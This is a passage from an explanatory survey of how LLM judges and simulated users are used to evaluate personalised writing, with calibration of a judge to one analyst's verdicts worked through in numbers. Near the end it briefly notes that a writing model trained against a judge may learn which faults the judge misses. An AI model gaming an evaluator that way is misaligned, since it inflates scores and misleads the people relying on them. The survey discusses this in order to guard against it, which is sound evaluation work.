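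Often nobody has written down the user's preferences. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents PARL, which learns a rubric from a user's past writing. A language model reads some of the user's texts, proposes yes-or-no criteria, and drops any that those same texts don't consistently meet. A new text's score is the share of the remaining criteria it meets. The researchers also trained the model to write rubrics that score the user's own texts above AI imitations.

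That training matters because a rubric can fit a user's history perfectly and still fail to distinguish the user's writing from imitations. Rubrics rewarded only for fitting the users' own text passed all the users' Amazon reviews and at least 99.8% of the imitations. With the full training, 93.1% of the users' own reviews met every criterion, compared with 90.5% for the best imitation method. The gap was wider on Reddit posts, at 84.8% against 77.0%. An ordinary LLM judge with the same history scored some generic AI posts above the users' own.

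PARL treats the user's own writing as the right answer, which may not suit the analyst. People sometimes want a model to write better than they do, and the analyst's old memos may contain undated sources. Training could also pick up signs that a human wrote the text, which have little to do with what the user wants.

A language model can also play the user in a conversation. In *LikeBench* (Rahman, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the model is given an invented persona, with 35 personality details and a conversational style, and a hidden agenda for each session. The assistant replies to its messages without seeing the persona, and the simulated user scores each reply from 1 to 5 on up to seven qualities, such as humour and formality, over ten sessions of five turns each. By these scores, DeepSeek R1 was 28% more likable than Qwen3, although Qwen3 remembered more facts about the user and got more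 of them right. Tests of memory alone would have missed that difference. However, all 50 users were invented, so the scores don't show that real people would agree.

### Guessing what a person prefers

*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) gave early evidence that LLM judges often mispredict what individual users prefer. The researchers gave language models descriptions of real people, asked which of two responses each person would prefer, and checked the answers against the preferences those people had reported. GPT-4, the best model overall, was right 73% of the time on the chatbot replies in PRISM, 64% on opinion surveys and 59% on responses to upsetting news articles. Random guessing would score 50%.

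The researchers blame much of this on profiles that lack the relevant information. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, does little to help predict what they like to drink. They therefore asked each model to rate its confidence from 1 to 100. When GPT-4's rating reached 80, it was right 91% of the time on PRISM and 80% on the surveys, but its rating was that high in only 12% of PRISM cases and 16% of survey cases. GPT-3.5's confidence was useless on the surveys, where it was right 57% of the time when confident and 58% when not.

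Crowd workers who didn't know the users did about as well as GPT-4 when given the same profiles. On 300 survey questions, their majority vote was right 63% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 62% of the time. Newer models can probably make better use of a profile, but no judge can use information that the profile leaves out.

A language model can predict a person's verdicts more accurately when it sees some of their past ones. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot replies, choosing one or staying neutral. A language model saw up to eight of one person's choices and predicted 60 of their others. The best setup was 9.9 percentage points more accurate than a judge with no examples, though most setups gained less. Adding the person's spoken reasons helped most, while adding logs of how they had moved through the page often made the predictions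 worse.

Some people were much harder to predict than others, especially those who often disagreed with the consensus. A personal judge may therefore work worst for the people who need it most, such as the analyst, whose rule about causal words is stricter than most offices would adopt.

### Whose verdicts count as human

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) ran the broadest test so far. They used 550 conversations from 50 real chatbot users to compare language models with people at three stages.

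In the first stage, a model listed lasting facts about each user. Annotators found problems with an additional 22% of the facts when the conversations were real rather than synthetic. A typical mistake was to conclude that a user was learning French because they had once asked for a translation.

Next, people and models decided which facts should affect the answer to a new request. Each annotator marked about 20% as relevant, while the models marked 40% to 60%. Average agreement (kappa) was 0.60 between models, 0.43 between annotators, and 0.30 between models and annotators. An evaluator who used several models to check one another would therefore have overestimated how well they matched human judgment.

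In the last stage, the models wrote a generic answer and a personalised one, using only facts the annotators had judged relevant. The annotators rated 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than the generic ones. Every LLM judge gave the personalised answers higher average ratings than the annotators did. The best judge's ratings correlated only weakly with the annotators' (about 0.37), but the annotators' ratings correlated just as weakly with each other (0.33), so this doesn't show that the judge was worse than another person would be. The inflated ratings are stronger evidence against the judges, because all the judges erred in the same direction.

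But the annotators were three strangers recruited online, who had to judge what would suit the 50 users, and the new requests came from a separate dataset. A user might welcome an answer that begins "Given your interest in machine learning" even if an annotator finds it presumptuous. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the user should ideally be the judge.

*Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (Li, Zhong and Kamalloo, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. Its LLM judge agreed with a human majority 90% of the time (kappa 0.80). The human raters were nine computer science graduate students, who made 419 choices between pairs of answers, picking the one that was more personalised and useful for a given profile. The profiles came from social media posts, so again the raters weren't the users.

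Both results can be true. Choosing between two answers is easier than rating one, and a majority vote removes much of the disagreement between people. The choices may also have been easier because some answers came from small models before training and others from the same models afterwards.

A judge that matches the majority can still be a poor fit for one person. Suppose the analyst faults 30 of 100 memos. Most colleagues accept looser causal wording, so the majority faults only 18 of those 30, and none of the other 70. A judge that copies the majority perfectly will agree with the analyst on 88% of memos but miss 12 of the 30 that the analyst faults (40%).

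| Study | Whose preferences were at issue | Who gave the human verdicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | People described in profiles | The same people | GPT-4 right 59% to 73% of the time on the three harder tasks |
| He and colleagues | Trained annotators | The same annotators | Up to 9.9 points better with a person's own examples |
| Zhang and colleagues | 50 chatbot users | Three other people | Judges' scores too high, correlation at most about 0.37 |
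| Li and colleagues | Social media users | Nine graduate students | 90% agreement with the majority |

The two studies that checked judges against the person in question don't support anything like 90% accuracy across all cases.

### When personal information should count

Even a judge that knows the user's preferences has to decide whether they apply. Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PERSEVALBENCH* with 403 invented conversation histories. In one, a user who wanted online-only events later accepts hybrid ones, so a reply that still insists on online-only events uses outdated information. Each history came with one sound and one faulty reply. The judge had to decide whether a reply used the user's information correctly, used too little of it or used too much.

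On the 100 histories that people also judged, two annotators each caught 94% of the replies that used too little. Kimi K2.5, the best judge with published results, caught 64%. It caught 70% of the replies that used too much, compared with the annotators' average of 56%, but it wrongly faulted 26% of the sound replies, compared with their 5.5%. The annotators weren't the users either, since the users were fictional, and the researchers had fixed the right answers in advance.

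Judges often detected a problem but labelled it as the opposite one. Across the full benchmark, they labelled 27% of the replies that used too little information as using too much. If the analyst's model left the range off an estimate, such a judge might label the reply as applying the rule too widely, and the provider would then weaken the rule instead of strengthening it.

Highlighting the relevant parts of the history helped only slightly, so finding the information wasn't the main difficulty. Showing judges the sound and faulty replies side by side helped much more. They picked the sound one 89% of the time, but when they scored each reply separately, the sound one scored higher in only 63% of pairs, mostly because of ties. The separate scores are the better guide because the analyst usually gets one memo at a time.

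### How much the wording of a persona matters

A simulated user's behaviour can also depend on how the evaluator words the profile. *Back in Style* (2026) compared two persona formats, one based on archetypes and the other on definitions. Claude Opus 5 followed its personas more closely with definitions, scoring 0.105 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for Gemini 3.5 Flash on its high setting barely changed (0.001), although two annotators who read a small sample of its conversations still tended to favour the definitions.

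Other studies found smaller effects of rewording prompts. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) reworded an instruction that made models give advice as native speakers of various languages. The main differences kept their direction, but their size and statistical significance changed. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that paraphrasing alone made little difference to how models represented a persona. A bigger problem was that simulated people often gave similar answers about images even where real groups strongly disagreed. Adding more than a thousand tokens of detail to a persona didn't fundamentally improve its match with human moral judgments.

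An evaluator should write each persona in several ways, run it on more than one model and trust the direction of a result more than its size. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) took a similar approach with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. In two household tasks, all three simulated higher satisfaction for users who put comfort first than for users who wanted devices to run for less time. But a result that holds across wordings and models may still be wrong about the real user. Simulated users are safer for finding faults, such as a correction that the model never stores, than for estimating how satisfied that user will be.

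### One model family in every role

Evaluations become circular when the model that supplies the preferences also judges the result. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained sets of models, with each model specialising in one quality, such as vivid imagery, and blended them to suit simulated personas. The personas first chose between pairs of outputs. After 100 choices, the personalised blends beat an equal blend in 92% of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 77% for image captions and 64% for stories.

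In these tests, the same language model, given the same persona description, made the choices and then judged the blends on new inputs. If the model misinterpreted the persona, it would have given higher scores to blends that reproduced the mistake. The study's margins of error also don't include how much the results could vary with a different persona description or judge.

The gains on stories remained when Shen and colleagues used a judge model from another developer. One of the authors also acted out two caption personas, a picture-book editor and a magazine editor, and preferred the matching blend in 95% and 97% of decided comparisons. However, that author knew the hypothesis and was following written descriptions. The results show that the method can follow a described taste, but not that a persona matches a real person.

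The problem is worse when one model family plays the assistant, the user and the judge. Suppose the real analyst would fault 30 of 100 memos, and in 12 of those the only fault is the phrase "driven by", which no model in the family marks as a fault. The simulated analyst corrects only the other 18, so further rounds of its feedback would never remove the phrase. If the assistant learns to avoid the faults in 15 of those 18, the judge's count of faulty memos falls from 18 to 3, a reduction of 83%, while the real analyst's count falls from 30 to 15, a reduction of 50%.

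Some evidence suggests that models' habits in answering carry over to their judging. Zhang and colleagues found that models that often mentioned users' personal details in their own answers also gave higher scores to answers that did so (a correlation of 0.90, though across only five models). Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely mentioned such details and gave lower scores to answers that did, while the human annotators were nearly indifferent to them.

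Using a judge from another model family removes some of this overlap. When Li and colleagues tried one, it ranked their models almost exactly as the original judge had (a correlation of 0.945). This agreement is good evidence that the rankings are reliable but weak evidence that they are valid. Models from different developers can make the same mistakes about what people want, so the evaluation needs verdicts from the user at some point.

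### Calibrating a judge to one person

To calibrate a judge, the evaluator tests it against the user's own verdicts and measures its mistakes:

1. Have the analyst mark about 140 randomly chosen memos against the written rules, with reasons. The analyst shouldn't see the judge's verdicts first, to avoid being swayed by them.
2. Use 40 of the memos to write the judge's instructions and supply its examples. Keep the other 100 for testing.
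3. Have the judge mark each test memo separately, giving a verdict on every rule and a confidence rating.
4. Compare the judge's agreement with the analyst's self-agreement, overall and for each rule.
5. Send memos on which the judge is unsure to the analyst.
6. Repeat the test regularly with new memos and new verdicts.

Here is how the 100 test memos might turn out:

| | Judge marked faulty | Judge marked sound |
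|---|---|---|
| Analyst marked faulty | 21 | 9 |
| Analyst marked sound | 6 | 64 |

The judge agrees with the analyst on 85 memos, the same rate at which the analyst agreed with their own earlier marks in the two-week test. A perfect judge would reach about 92%, the ceiling set by noise in the analyst's marks. For comparison, a judge that passed every memo would score 70%.

A model judge and the analyst can have the same agreement rate but make different kinds of mistakes. The analyst may slip on different memos each time, while a judge that misunderstands a rule will probably repeat the mistake every month. If eight of the nine faulty memos the judge missed contain causal claims, the analyst should keep checking the rule on causal claims personally.

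The evaluator can use the judge's confidence to decide which memos to pass to the analyst. Suppose the judge is confident about 70 of the 100 test memos and right on 65 of them (93%), but right on only 20 of the other 30 (67%). If the analyst reads only the uncertain memos, they have 70% fewer to read. They should also audit a random sample of the confident verdicts. The evaluator should choose the confidence threshold using the first 40 memos, and report how many memos it excludes. A confidence rating is better than letting the judge call a tie, because the models that Dong and colleagues tested rarely called ties on the hardest task.

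A judge's raw count of faulty memos needs the same kind of correction as the analyst's own marks. This judge catches 70% of the memos the analyst would fault (21 of 30) and wrongly flags 8.6% of the sound ones (6 of 70). The corrected rate is:

fault rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

If the judge marks all 200 memos from month 6 and flags 32 (16%), the estimated share of faulty memos is (0.16 − 0.086) / (0.70 − 0.086) = 12%, or 24 memos. About 15 of the 32 flags would be false alarms. The 95% interval runs from none to about 50 faulty memos, so this judge couldn't confirm the improvement since month 1 with much precision. Marking more memos with the judge would help only a little. Even with thousands, the margin would be about ten percentage points either way, because the judge's error rates are estimated from only 100 of the analyst's verdicts.

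The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on new memos. That rate may change if the provider updates the judge, the memos change or the analyst revises a rule. It is especially likely to change if the provider has trained the writing model to score well with the judge, because the model may have learned which faults the judge misses. In all these cases the evaluator needs new verdicts from the analyst.

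If agreement falls from 85% to 70%, the evaluator can look for the cause by having both the judge and the analyst mark the old memos in the anchor set again. If the judge's verdicts have changed, the provider has probably altered the judge. If the analyst's verdicts have changed more than they usually do, the analyst's standard has changed and the judge needs new examples. If neither has changed, the new memos probably contain faults or topics that the judge handles badly.

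The old version of the judge is still worth keeping if the provider allows it. Its examples reflect the analyst's month 1 standard, so it could replace the colleague who marks month 6 memos by the old rules.
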